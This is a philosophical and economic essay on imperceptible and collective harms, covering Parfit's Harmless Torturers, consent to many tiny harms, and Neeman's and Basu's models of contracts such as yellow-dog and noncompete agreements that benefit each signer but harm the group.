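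An ordinary person would notice the pattern after a few weeks, while the advances were still good for him, and would later feel the pain getting worse. The operator's silence would therefore harm him less than it harms the amnesiac. Silence would be much more serious if the damage stayed hidden until the end, as with a drug that causes no symptoms before the hundredth dose. Solove's imaginary woman also had no warning, since she safely disclosed 50,000 facts before one more revealed something damaging. The case for a duty to disclose the end state is strongest when the person making the offers can foresee it and the person accepting them can't.

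The self-torturer's choices harm no one else, and no competitor will take the money if he refuses it. Yet he can agree to every step and reach a result he would have rejected at the start. Arntzenius and McCarthy also apply their argument to groups in which each person's act does an apparently imperceptible harm to someone else.

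## Effects too small to notice: Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

A thousand people can together torture someone even if each raises her pain by an amount too small for her to notice, so that none of them seems to have hurt her. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this case famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wanted to refute the common excuse that one person's act makes no difference when very many people act, which he blamed on five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. The victims in his examples haven't consented to anything, but the examples matter here because we need to know whether an unnoticeable effect is a harm before we can ask what a person gives up by agreeing to it.

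### The five mistakes

The first mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people are already going. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share is a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty, which looks better than ten. But the others would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no one and the ten people die. Now suppose that only three people are going and no one else can come. Your share would be twenty-five lives, yet you should join them even if you could save fifty people elsewhere, because without you all hundred miners die. Parfit instead compares everything that would happen if you did the act with everything that would happen if you didn't.

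The second mistake is to ignore what sets of acts do. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. His death is overdetermined. It would still have happened if either gunman alone had acted differently, so by the comparison Parfit recommends, neither harmed him. Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms no one by itself. To keep bystanders out of the set, he included only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire isn't in the group because a change in his behavior isn't needed.

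It is also a mistake to treat a very small chance as no chance. Parfit cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The country had about 200 million people, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice what that candidate's victory would be worth to the average American. If the inconvenience of voting is equivalent to losing $10, voting is still worthwhile for the country as a whole when that victory would be worth more than $5 per person.

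The fourth mistake is to ignore small effects on large numbers of people. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves himself some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Few people would complain about two seconds, but together the others lose more than half an hour, and if most people drive, everyone loses a lot of time every day. Parfit's fishermen ruin themselves in the same way. Each takes as many fish as he can from a shared lake, which slightly lowers everyone else's catch, and after a few seasons they can't feed themselves or their children. The winter train passengers in Ithaca, who lost two cents whenever someone else switched to driving, have the same problem.

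The fifth mistake is to think that an effect can't make an act right or wrong if nobody could notice it. This mistake is harder to dismiss than the fourth, because a two-second delay is real, but a pain that no one can notice may not be a pain.

### Drops of Water and the Harmless Torturers

Parfit adapted his main example of a benefit from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from intense thirst. A thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will go out to the men, who will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit stipulates that the water won't affect anyone's health, so it can benefit the men only by relieving the pain of thirst.

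Once a hundred people have poured in their pints, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and we can assume that he wouldn't notice a thousandth of a pint more. It then seems that none of the other nine hundred people has a reason to add his water. Yet if they all keep their water, the men get a tenth of what they could have had. Parfit thought that each of the nine hundred clearly ought to pour, and that this refutes the fifth mistake.

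Parfit gives a similar case about pain, the Harmless Torturers. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turns the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. After they have all done this, every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. It is hard to believe that the new method makes the torturers innocent.

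The reply that pain can't become better or worse by an amount the person couldn't notice leads to the same difficulty as the self-torturer's neighbouring settings. If that reply were right, no extra pint added to the shared supply would ever make a man's thirst less painful. So if "at least as bad as" is transitive, drinking a whole pint would do no more for him than drinking a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

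Parfit concluded that pain can change imperceptibly. He thought a pain is worse if the person minds it more, and that someone can mind it slightly more without noticing. People make small mistakes in reporting their other experiences, so they could make them about pain too. He added that anyone who would rather give up transitivity must accept that many acts can together make a pain much worse even if no single act makes it worse. On either view, the torturers can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody noticed the effect of any single act.

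### Why each torturer acts wrongly

Parfit gave two explanations of what each torturer does wrong. The first is that the torturer adds a real but unnoticed amount to every victim's pain. A thousandth of a severe pain, inflicted on each of a thousand people, adds up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. The second is that he knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, whether or not his own button press hurts anyone.

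To compare these explanations, Parfit imagined a day when only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and pressing his button affects them exactly as the 501st press would on an ordinary day. He acts wrongly if each press is wrong because of the pain it adds, but not if it is wrong because he belongs to a group of torturers, since he is alone. Parfit was inclined to condemn him but knew many people who weren't, so in 1984 he recommended the appeal to groups as less controversial.

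He soon became less satisfied with it. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) quotes a 1987 reprint in which Parfit asks how it could matter whether the torturer acts "jointly with other agents, or with Nature". In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough, unfinished draft, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups as a matter of theory. He now thought we could always explain what is wrong by single acts, and he sorted the cases by asking what would have happened if only one person had acted differently.

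If one person in Drops of Water keeps his pint, the outcome is slightly worse. Each pint does the same good however many other people pour, so the effects are additive and we can judge each person by what his own pint does.

In cases of overdetermination, the outcome would have been the same whatever any one person did. If the cart is already full when you arrive, adding your pint will only make a pint overflow, so you have no reason to add it. Parfit now said that neither gunman acted wrongly in the "objective" sense, which depends on all the facts, because the man would have died anyway. But if neither knew about the other, each had good reason to think he was killing someone who would otherwise live, which is enough to blame him. If they agreed in advance that both would shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because he made it likely that the other would shoot. It is harder to say what is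 wrong if two strangers are each certain that the other will fire. Parfit suggested that they may deserve blame for their motives.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, offers another answer for the gunmen. Each shot is causally connected to the death even if the man would have died without it, and that connection could make the shot wrong regardless of whether the gunmen form a group.

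In a coordination problem, the group could have done better together, but any one member who acted differently would have made things worse. Suppose two rescuers who can't communicate both go to a mountain where together they can save two climbers. If both had gone to another mountain, they could have saved ten, but one rescuer alone could have saved nobody on either. Parfit thought that they don't need a separate duty to the group. Each should predict where the other will go, and the mountain with ten climbers is the obvious choice.

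Parfit also gave a new version of his lone torturer case. A torturer's innocent nephew visits on a holiday, and his uncle invites him to try the machines, which are already half on. The uncle says this is because lightning caused a short circuit. If that is true, the nephew would be acting alone, but if other torturers have secretly pressed their buttons, he would be adding to what they did. The victims would feel the same either way, and Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button would be the same too.

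Another problem for the appeal to groups is deciding who belongs to the group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that a torturer whose press makes no difference to the pain can deny that his press is one of the acts that together cause it. Parfit says in his draft that we have to count the people whose acts have real but imperceptible effects. But if those effects are real, we can explain what is wrong with each act without mentioning the group.

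Nefsky also considers a definition of the group by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people act together when each intends to do his part in a shared project. Suppose we are having a picnic and you spread the blanket over a flower bed while I fetch the drinks. Kutz thinks that I too owe the gardener some response, even though I did nothing wrong. This definition fits torturers who work together but not motorists, who have no shared project. It also may show only that a torturer owes the victim something afterwards, not that he should have acted differently.

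McMahan agrees that collaboration doesn't matter, but he thinks the total pain a torturer causes isn't the whole explanation either. In his version of the case, each small pain is barely noticeable. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each give a slight shock to a thousand people but have no victims in common, so a million people feel one almost negligible pain each. Every Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer does, yet what she does seems much less serious. McMahan concludes that how badly off the victim ends up also matters. Adding a slight pain to someone's agony is worse than giving it to someone who is otherwise comfortable, even if the rest of the agony comes from insect bites.

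### Whether some press must hurt

Parfit's appeal to single acts requires pain to increase by amounts that nobody can notice. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to condemn the torturers without that assumption. He starts with a shop where the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably make no difference to how many he orders. But if the day's sales turn out to be an exact multiple of 25, he would have ordered one crate fewer without her purchase. If she has no idea how many chickens will sell, the chance of this is 1 in 25, so her expected effect is

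1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

More generally, if n acts together cause a harm B by crossing a threshold, and each act is equally likely to be the one that crosses it, the expected harm of each is B/n. Each act is worth doing only if its expected benefit exceeds B/n.

This reasoning depends on what the customer knows. If she is certain that 66 other chickens will sell that day, hers will be the 67th, and the butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys it. Kagan accepts that her purchase then does no harm, unless it encourages other people to buy chicken. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the wider appeal to expected effects. Real supply chains contain spare stock and waste, so a shopper may have good reason to think she is far from a threshold. The average effect of a purchase may then overstate the expected effect of hers.

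Pain may not have thresholds of this kind. Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explain that Glover separated absolute thresholds, such as the line between winning and losing an election, from discrimination thresholds, which are limits on what people can tell apart. The chicken case involves an absolute threshold, but the torturer case seems to involve only a discrimination threshold.

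Kagan denies that a series like the torturers' is possible. He doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse. Suppose we ask a victim, after each of a thousand switches, whether she is in pain. She says no at the start and yes at the end, so her answer must change at some switch. Kagan infers that her state after that switch feels different from the one before it. If so, that switch makes a difference to how she feels, and we can apply the same calculation as for the chickens.

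Nefsky replied in the same year that the victim's answers don't prove this. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) explains how both sets of answers could be sincere. After every switch, the victim might say that the pain feels just as it did one switch earlier, but she might also say that she isn't in pain after one switch and is after the next. The boundary between discomfort and pain is vague, so the change in her answer needn't show that this switch crossed a line. If there is no such line, no torturer has even a small chance of crossing it.

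In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks that Nefsky exposes serious gaps in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that Kagan's conclusion is false. That seems right, because the victim's feeling must change somewhere, as it must on the self-torturer's dial, even if she can't tell where. But a change in pain that she can't detect is what Parfit meant by an imperceptible harm, so Kagan can't avoid such harms as easily as he hoped. If he accepts them, his calculation works even without a noticeable threshold. Whether the pain rises a little with every press or in fifty larger jumps, a torturer who has no idea where the increases come should expect his press to add a thousandth of the total.

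Spiekermann instead accepts that no single press changes the pain the victim experiences. He thinks "feels the same as" need not be transitive, so a thousand such presses can still take her from comfort to agony. To explain why pressing is wrong, he considers what a press might do in combination with others. Suppose the victim always notices two extra presses but never one. Each press then belongs to many pairs that would make a noticeable difference. If the other torturer in a pair may or may not press, pressing adds to the expected harm in this wider sense.

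This covers gradual cases without requiring unnoticed pains. But Spiekermann accepts that if 999 torturers have already pressed and nothing can undo it, the last one is permitted to press too, because no pair of presses is still undecided. That is hard to believe, since his press adds as much current as anyone else's. It also makes whether a press is wrong depend on when the other torturers decided, which doesn't seem to matter to the victim.

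We don't need to settle this dispute in many everyday cases, because the same person repeats the act. A motorist may be right that one short drive makes no noticeable difference, but he takes thousands of them. Spiekermann cites the philosopher John Broome's estimate that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a developed country will destroy more than six months of healthy human life.

Nefsky also imagines torturers who each gain something noticeable by pressing the button. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) replies that these gains don't create a new problem for people who judge acts by their consequences. If each gain is worth more than the pain the press adds, a thousand gains are worth more than the total pain, and we should accept the result. If each gain is worth less, each press was wrong. This is the telescoping argument again, with the victim's losses included in the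 sum. The reply works only if a gain to the torturer can make up for a loss to the victim, which many people deny.

### A thousand permissions

Now suppose the victim consents. A thousand operators each offer her $5 for permission to turn up her machine by one notch for one day. They tell her truthfully that she won't notice any single notch. She signs a thousand forms, the operators all turn up the machine on the same Monday, and she spends the day in agony. She has $5,000 but would gladly give it back to have avoided the pain.

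Her consent removes the objection that the operators are passing a current through her body without permission. Doing that to someone wrongs them even if they don't feel it, just as a stranger who strokes a sleeping passenger's hair wrongs her even if she doesn't wake. The original torturers therefore wrong their victims whether or not any single press hurts. Parfit noticed in 1988 that torturers deserve blame for reasons other than the effects of their acts, so he also used an example of motorists who fail to repair their exhausts. If her consent is valid, none of the operators wrongs her merely by turning his notch.

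Whether she can still complain about the total depends partly on which of Parfit's explanations is right. If her agony consists of a thousand small increases in pain, she has waived her claim against every one of them, and there is no other pain to complain about. If the operators also owed her a duty as a group not to torture her, her thousand separate waivers don't release them from it, because none of the forms mentions that duty and agglomeration isn't valid. So although both explanations condemn the original torturers, only the appeal to groups leaves her with a claim she hasn't waived. That claim is plausible if the operators planned the day together, but much less so if they are strangers who each asked for one notch.

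The operators may still be acting badly. Suppose she would need $50,000 to accept a day of such pain. Each notch then does her $50 of harm on average, and she gets $5 for it. An operator who understands this has a good reason not to turn his notch, even if she has signed. But people can validly consent to things that are bad for them, so this doesn't show that he violates her rights.

She has a better complaint if she misunderstood what she was signing. Suppose the forms don't give a date, and she assumes the notches will come on a thousand different days. She would then never feel anything, and $5,000 would be an excellent bargain. An operator who knows that all the notches are due on Monday is adding to her agony, and McMahan argues that this is more serious than giving her an isolated shock. On Dougherty's view of scope, the operator may not have permission to do that, because the operator's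 evidence doesn't support the interpretation that she intends to allow it. Someone who thinks she consented simply to one notch on one day would say that the operator does have permission but should have told her the date.

His failure to warn her also matters much more than the notch he turns. One notch adds about a thousandth of the pain, but a warning from any operator could have prevented all of it, because she would have refused to let the operators use the same day. If every operator knew about Monday and none told her, he can't reply that someone else would have warned her, because nobody did. She therefore has a serious complaint against each operator who knew.

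An operator who didn't know, and had no reason to ask, is in the same position as Ann, who borrowed the car without knowing that Ben would take the bicycle. If someone arranged for all the operators to come on Monday, the victim can complain about him instead. He never asked for her permission, so none of her thousand waivers covers him. If nobody knew and the dates coincided by chance, she has suffered terribly but no one has wronged her.

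Suppose instead that the forms give the date, and she understands that a thousand notches will be agony. Then she has only a weak complaint about having agreed, like a self-torturer whose operator has disclosed everything. But if she can withdraw her consent, she may still be able to end the pain on Monday by telling everyone to stop. Each operator must then turn his notch back. He can't refuse on the grounds that one notch makes no noticeable difference, because he needed her permission to have it on at all.

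Most real victims of small effects haven't consented to them. A motorist, for example, has no agreement with the people who breathe his exhaust. Parfit's fishermen could more easily give each other permission, since all of them cause the damage and suffer from it. Each might agree to let every other catch as much as he can, because no one else's fishing noticeably reduces his own catch. If they all agree knowing that the fish will run out, none of them can complain about another when that happens. Parfit warned against assuming that people have done no great harm if nobody has grounds for a serious complaint. The fishermen would still have lost their living, and their children, who didn't agree to anything, would go hungry too.

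## Contracts that suit each signer and harm the group

Nobody planned the ruin of Parfit's fishermen, but someone who would gain from a group's loss can sometimes bring it about by offering each member a small payment. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, and their union is worth $100 a year to each of them if they all keep the right to join it. The union loses strength as workers give up that right. If a is the share who have given it up, the union is worth 100(1 − a) dollars a year to every worker, including those who gave up the right, because the company pays everyone the wages that the union wins. The employer offers each worker $1 a year to sign a promise never to join.

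A worker who signs gains $1 but loses 10 cents because her signing slightly weakens the union. She is 90 cents better off than if she had refused, whatever the others do. Her signature also costs each of the other 999 workers 10 cents, or $99.90 in total.

| Workers who have signed | Each signer has | Each non-signer has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | $100.00 |
| 1 | $100.90 | $99.90 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $99.00 |
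| 11 | $99.90 | $98.90 |
| 500 | $51.00 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $1.00 | – |

Once eleven workers have signed, every worker is worse off than at the start, but the twelfth still gains 90 cents by signing. If the employer had called a meeting and offered everyone $1 to end the union, they would all have voted no. He can get 1,000 signatures by asking them separately, although each worker has agreed only to give up her own membership.

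### Neeman's model

The economist Zvika Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, uses a general model of such offers to argue that the law should restrict some voluntary agreements. Each person in a group of n either signs or refuses. Her payoff is

- f(a) + Δ if she signs
- f(a) if she refuses

where a is the share of the group who sign, counting her, and Δ is the bonus. The function f never rises as a rises, and it reaches zero when everyone signs. In the union example, f(a) is 100(1 − a) and Δ is 1. People who refuse are in effect paying for something the whole group enjoys, and people who sign are free riding on them.

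If f falls smoothly and the group is large enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to sign. An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. Group size matters because a signer bears part of the damage she does. In a company of 50 workers, one signature would reduce the union's value to the signer by $2, so she would turn down the $1 offer. With 1,000 workers she would lose only 10 cents, so she would accept. The employer can therefore offer less per worker as the workforce grows.

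There can be a better equilibrium if f drops suddenly. Suppose the union is worth $100 to each worker as long as at least 500 of the 1,000 refuse to sign, and nothing otherwise. If exactly 500 refuse, each of them is pivotal, which in Neeman's model means that her signature would do so much damage that she is better off refusing. By signing, she would gain $1 and lose $100. The 500 signers have $101 each because the other 500 refused.

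Neeman doubts that this balance would last. A worker will prefer to take the dollar if she suspects that too few others are refusing for her refusal to matter, or that enough are refusing without her. He supposes that each person has some chance of being an altruist who always refuses or an egotist who always signs. Nobody can then predict the exact number of signatures, and he proves that the probability of any ordinary person being pivotal falls to zero as the group grows.

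The chance that one worker's refusal saves the union may fall slowly as the company grows. Suppose a worker thinks each of her 999 colleagues is as likely to sign as to refuse. The chance that exactly 499 of them refuse, so that her refusal saves the union, is about 2.5%. Refusing is then worth $2.50 to her on average, so she should refuse. In a company of 10,000 with a threshold of 5,000, the chance is about 0.8% and refusing is worth 80 cents, so she should sign. But the contest is rarely so close. If she expects 60% of her colleagues to sign, her refusal has practically no chance of deciding the outcome, even in a company of 1,000.

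An employer might try more complicated offers, such as a contract that takes effect only if certain other people accept. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, shows that such offers can make every person pivotal if everything works perfectly. But he also shows that a little noise, such as the chance that a reply gets lost in the mail, undoes this in a large group, provided the expected number of lost replies keeps growing with the group.

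All of this assumes people count only their own payoffs. A worker who gave her colleagues' losses the same weight as her own would compare her gain of 90 cents with their combined loss of $99.90 and refuse, even though no colleague would miss the 10 cents each would lose.

### Exclusive discounts and bought votes

Neeman's first application is to a monopolist who wants to keep out a rival. Suppose 1,000 customers each buy one machine a year for $10. A rival could enter the market and lower the price to $6, but only if at least 400 customers are free to buy from it. The monopolist needs 601 customers to sign a contract to buy only from him. In return he gives them 5 cents off and promises that they will always pay at least 5 cents less than his other customers.

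That promise makes the contract attractive. If the rival enters, the monopolist has to charge customers who haven't signed $6 to keep them, so signers pay $5.95. If the rival stays out, signers pay $9.95 and everyone else pays $10. A customer therefore saves 5 cents by signing either way, unless her signature is the one that keeps the rival out. If 601 customers reason this way, they each give up a $4 price cut to save 5 cents.

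Neeman argues that a monopolist with many customers only has to compensate each one for the effect of her own signature, which is usually nothing. Some economists and lawyers had argued that contracts couldn't suit each signer and still harm the group. Richard Posner, to whom Neeman is replying, wrote in 1976 that customers would be unlikely to help strengthen a monopoly without compensation for losing cheaper suppliers. That would be true of a single customer who bought all the machines.

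A counteroffer from the rival helps, but not always enough. Suppose entry would cost the monopolist $4,400 in profit, earn the rival $1,200 and save the customers $4,000, for a net gain of $800. The rival can afford to pay 400 customers up to $3 each to stay free. The monopolist can afford up to $4.40 for each of the 1,000 customers, so he offers them all slightly more than $3 and keeps the rival out. Each customer now gets about $3 instead of 5 cents but still loses the $4 price cut, and the $800 net gain is lost. The customers could add their own money to the rival's offer, but each would prefer to leave that to the others.

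Vote buying works the same way. Suppose every voter in a referendum wants policy A, and a foreign corporation wants policy B. If the corporation may buy votes, each voter can expect that her vote won't decide the result, so she may as well sell it for a dollar. Neeman argues that the price of a vote reflects how much the voter cares about the result multiplied by her chance of deciding it, and in a large electorate that chance is tiny. The price therefore needn't reflect how much she cares. This answers defenders of vote trading, who point out that it lets people who care little about an issue sell to people who care a lot. The economist James Tobin even wrote that a good graduate student could easily prove that such trades benefit both buyer and seller.

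### Yellow-dog contracts and the 1932 Act

In the early twentieth century, many American employers required workers to sign contracts like the one in the union example, promising not to join a union. Unions called these "yellow-dog contracts" because they said only a yellow dog would agree to one. The Supreme Court upheld them in 1917, and Congress made them unenforceable in 1932 with the Norris–LaGuardia Act.

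Unlike the employer in Neeman's version, the historical employers made signing a condition of employment. A worker who refused had to look for another job, which is enough to explain why she signed, without a theory of free riding. In Neeman's version, a worker who refuses keeps her job, and the employer pays signers a bonus and guarantees them the union wage. The guarantee matters as much as the monopolist's promise about prices, because it lets signers share in what the refusers achieve. Without it, a worker would lose the union wage by signing and would want far more than $1 to sign.

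In the *Norris-LaGuardia Act* (1932), the U.S. Congress declared that the individual unorganized worker is "commonly helpless to exercise actual liberty of contract". This argument about bargaining power doesn't apply to Neeman's workers, who can refuse and lose only a dollar. Neeman's argument would still give a reason to stop these contracts even if everyone could easily find another job.

It may also be the safer argument. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) objects to cancelling contracts just because one side is much more powerful. If courts did that regularly, he says, rich people would stop making contracts with poor people, who would then find it harder to get loans.

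The Act stopped federal courts from enforcing yellow-dog contracts but didn't punish anyone for offering or signing one. The provision is still in govinfo's text of the US Code. An employer who can't hold workers to their promise has little reason to pay them for it. Britain's Ballot Act of 1872 worked against vote buying in a similar way, since a buyer can't enforce a deal if the ballot is secret.

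Neeman admits that yellow-dog contracts needn't make society poorer. In the union example, the workers lose $99,000 between them, but if the union's only effect was to raise wages, the employer gains that amount. He adds that workers without a union may have less reason to learn new skills, because their employer would keep most of the benefit. Apart from such effects, the case against the contracts depends on whether the workers or the employer ought to have the money.

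### Basu's harmless signatures

Each signature in the union example costs other people 10 cents. Basu wanted to know whether signatures could add up to a loss even if none of them harmed anyone individually. He generally favors letting people make their own contracts, and once wrote to a California judge in support of a lender whose 12% loan had broken the state's 11% limit. He also accepts that the government shouldn't block a Pareto improvement, except where repeating such improvements leads to an outcome that isn't one. So he looked for cases where someone with these views could still support a ban.

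His first case has infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that working conditions are worth 100 to everyone if only finitely many people sign a certain contract, and 0 if infinitely many do. Odd-numbered people also gain 1 by signing, while even-numbered people would lose 1. One more signature can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no single signature affects anyone else. All the odd-numbered people therefore sign, and because there are infinitely many of them, they end up with 1 each and the even-numbered people with 0. If the law had banned the contract, everyone would have had 100.

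The second case has only three players. Write 1 for a player who signs and 0 for one who doesn't, so that (1,0,0) means that only the first has signed. Each player prefers to sign, whatever the others do, and doesn't care whether any one of the others signs. But she does care if both of the others sign, and she would rather nobody signed than that everybody did. Now let them sign in turn:

(0,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1)

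Each move makes the player who signs better off and leaves the other two indifferent, so it is a Pareto improvement. Yet all three players prefer the starting point to the final outcome.

The telescoping argument covers only finite chains and transitive preferences, and each of Basu's cases violates one of those conditions. In the infinite case, everyone is at least as well off as at the start after any finite number of signatures, and the loss comes only with the whole infinite series, as with the wine that improves every day. In the three-player case, indifference isn't transitive. The first player is indifferent between (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), and between (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), but she prefers (1,0,0) to (1,1,1).

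Basu defends such preferences with the example of grains of sugar in coffee. But if players are indifferent only because they don't notice small changes, three players aren't enough to produce an overall loss that they would notice. Suppose a player notices only changes worth at least 1 to her. To prefer signing, she must gain at least 1 from it. If she doesn't notice when one other player signs, she must lose less than 1 from it, so she loses less than 2 when both others sign. Her overall loss from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) is then less than 1, which she wouldn't notice either. Four players can be enough. If a player gains 1 from signing and loses 0.7 from each of the other three signatures, her overall loss is 1.1, which she does notice.

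In this four-player version, though, the signatures only seem harmless because the others don't notice that each one leaves them 0.7 worse off. Basu similarly suggests that people may have "subliminal" preferences, which are transitive and agree with every strict preference they express. By those preferences, at least one of the three moves in his game makes the first player worse off, and the game is like Neeman's. Basu points out that a government relying on them would be overruling what people say they want.

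### Whether any real signature is harmless

Real groups of workers are finite, so the infinite case can't describe them exactly. The other case, which relies on intransitive indifference, may describe them, depending on what they lose. It can't explain a loss of pay, because comparisons between amounts of money are transitive. If a thousand contracts leave someone's pay $99 lower than it would have been, at least one of those contracts must have lowered it.

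Modern noncompete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a competing employer, provide some evidence of this kind of loss. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, studied changes in American state law between 1991 and 2014 that made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. In areas where people commute across a state border, earnings fell in a state that made noncompetes easier to enforce, and fell about three-quarters as much on the other side of the border, where the law hadn't changed. The cross-border estimate is fairly uncertain (p = 0.059), but the effect was close to zero where nearly all the area's jobs were on the side with the unchanged law, as we would expect if it came from the neighboring state. *Mobility Constraint Externalities*, an earlier article, found that where noncompetes are common and enforceable,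 even workers who haven't signed one get fewer job offers and lower wages.

These studies measure the effect of laws and of many contracts together, so they don't show the effect of one signature. The damage might come in jumps. If a firm drops its plan to open a local office only when too few workers are free to join it, most signatures do nothing and an occasional one does a lot of harm. This would still be Neeman's kind of case, because a worker who doesn't know which signatures do the harm is in the same position as Kagan's chicken buyer.

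Basu's second case may fit other losses better. His main example is a job contract that pays well but allows the employer to sexually harass the worker, and people's indifference to small changes in how employers treat workers may not be transitive. But a single change that nobody notices can still have an effect, as we saw with Parfit's torturers.

Both economists also assume that each signer knows what she is signing and gains by it, which may often be false. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr randomly varied the pay and the noncompete clauses in about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters at two finance firms. Removing the clause raised workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12–17%. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them about it after the job, and the researchers found no sign that people chose jobs with noncompetes for higher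 pay. These contracts may therefore harm the people who sign them as well as everyone else, which is a simpler objection than Neeman's or Basu's.

### Banning a class of contracts

Basu concludes that a government may ban a whole class of contracts even if each one alone is harmless. He imagines a moral adviser to the players in the three-player game. If each player asks her separately what to do, she should tell each one to sign, since signing helps that player and harms nobody. If she has to give one rule for everyone, she should tell them all to refuse. A law is more like the rule, because it applies to every contract of a certain kind.

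If a worker accepts a dangerous job for the extra money, Basu thinks we have no right to stop her for her own good. On his view, a ban on dangerous work exists to protect other workers, especially those most afraid of danger, whose wages may fall if many people accept such jobs.

But a ban also costs the willing worker her extra pay, so some people gain from it and others lose. The Pareto principle can't settle such cases, and Basu (2003), in *Global Labor Standards and Local Freedoms*, adds a moral judgement that can. He thinks someone who likes to sleep four days a week can't complain if he is poorer as a result, but nobody should be worse off for not wanting to be sexually harassed. This judgement supports the ban, while the argument about large numbers only removes an objection to it.

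Neeman's reading makes bans easier to defend in one respect. In Basu's cases, once a ban is in place, letting one person sign would help her and harm nobody, and the next person could ask for an exception on the same grounds. The government therefore has to refuse requests that are individually harmless. In the union example, each exception costs the other workers $99.90, so the government can refuse each one because of the harm to them.

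But this reason seems to apply to nearly everything. Neeman himself says that almost every economic action harms some outsider. Renting an apartment slightly raises rents for everyone else who is looking, and a new bakery takes customers from the old one. If a small loss to outsiders, repeated many times, were enough to justify a ban, almost any contract could be banned. Basu has the same worry. He complains that economists use "externality" as an alibi for intervention, and in *Global Labour Standards versus Freedom of Choice* he warns against using his own argument that way.

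The best answer is probably to consider how large the losses are, not just whether there are any. Suppose the union were worth only 50 cents to each worker at full strength. Each signature would still harm the other 999 workers, but by only about 50 cents in total, and the signer would gain almost $1. If everyone signed, each would have $1 instead of 50 cents, so the workers would be glad to have this contract even though it has the same form as before.

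We also have to count everyone else's gains. The new bakery's customers may gain more than the old baker loses. The exclusive contracts for machines cause a net loss of $800, even counting the monopolist's profits. The yellow-dog contracts may cause no net loss, since the employer gains what the workers lose, so anyone who wants to ban them on Neeman's grounds must also show that they discourage training or that the workers have a better claim to the money.

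Neeman accepts that this has to be decided case by case. Basu goes further and puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. In some developing countries, workers must give up their right to bargain collectively to get a job in an export processing zone, an area with special rules for exporting firms. This is close to a yellow-dog contract, and Basu dislikes it. But he says a ban could hurt the workers it is meant to protect, so we have to allow the practice unless someone can show that a general argument for intervening applies to these zones.

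## Races to the bottom: when others' acceptance makes refusal costlier

In Neeman's union example, a worker who refuses to sign gives up $1, however many of her colleagues have signed. In many other cases, the more people accept, the more a person loses by refusing. Suppose, for example, that four bakers in a small town all close on Sundays. If one opens, she wins customers from the other three, who must then choose between losing trade and losing their day off.

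Suppose each baker's week is worth 100 to her when all four shops close on Sunday, counting both her profit and her free day. Opening reduces that by 12 in wages and lost rest. The town buys the same amount of bread however many shops open, so the open shops gain only what the closed ones lose, split equally among them. A closed shop loses 5 if one rival opens, 12 if two do and 21 if all three do, as more of its customers get used to shopping on Sundays.

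| Rivals open on Sunday | Her week if she stays closed | Her week if she opens | Gain from opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 103 | 3 |
| 1 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 88 | 95 | 7 |
| 3 | 79 | 88 | 9 |

Opening is better in every row, so they all open. Each of them then has 88, and none has more customers than she started with. This is a race to the bottom, in which people give up something they value to gain an edge and end up with neither. For the last baker to open, the telescoping sum is −5 − 7 − 9 + 9 = −12. She agreed only to the final change of +9, which she correctly judged to be a gain.

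The rising gain from opening can also draw in people who would have refused at the start. A baker who values her Sunday at 6, more than the others do, would stay closed if one rival opened, because she would gain 5 and lose 6. After two had opened, her gain would exceed 6, so she would open too.

*Negative Externalities, Competition, and Consumer Choice* (Nagler 2010) studies choices like these, which do more harm to people who don't make the same choice than to people who do. For example, a tall car blocks the view from lower ones, which gives other drivers a reason to buy a tall car too. Exhaust fumes give a cyclist no such reason to buy a car, because they bother drivers and cyclists alike.

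### Contests for rank

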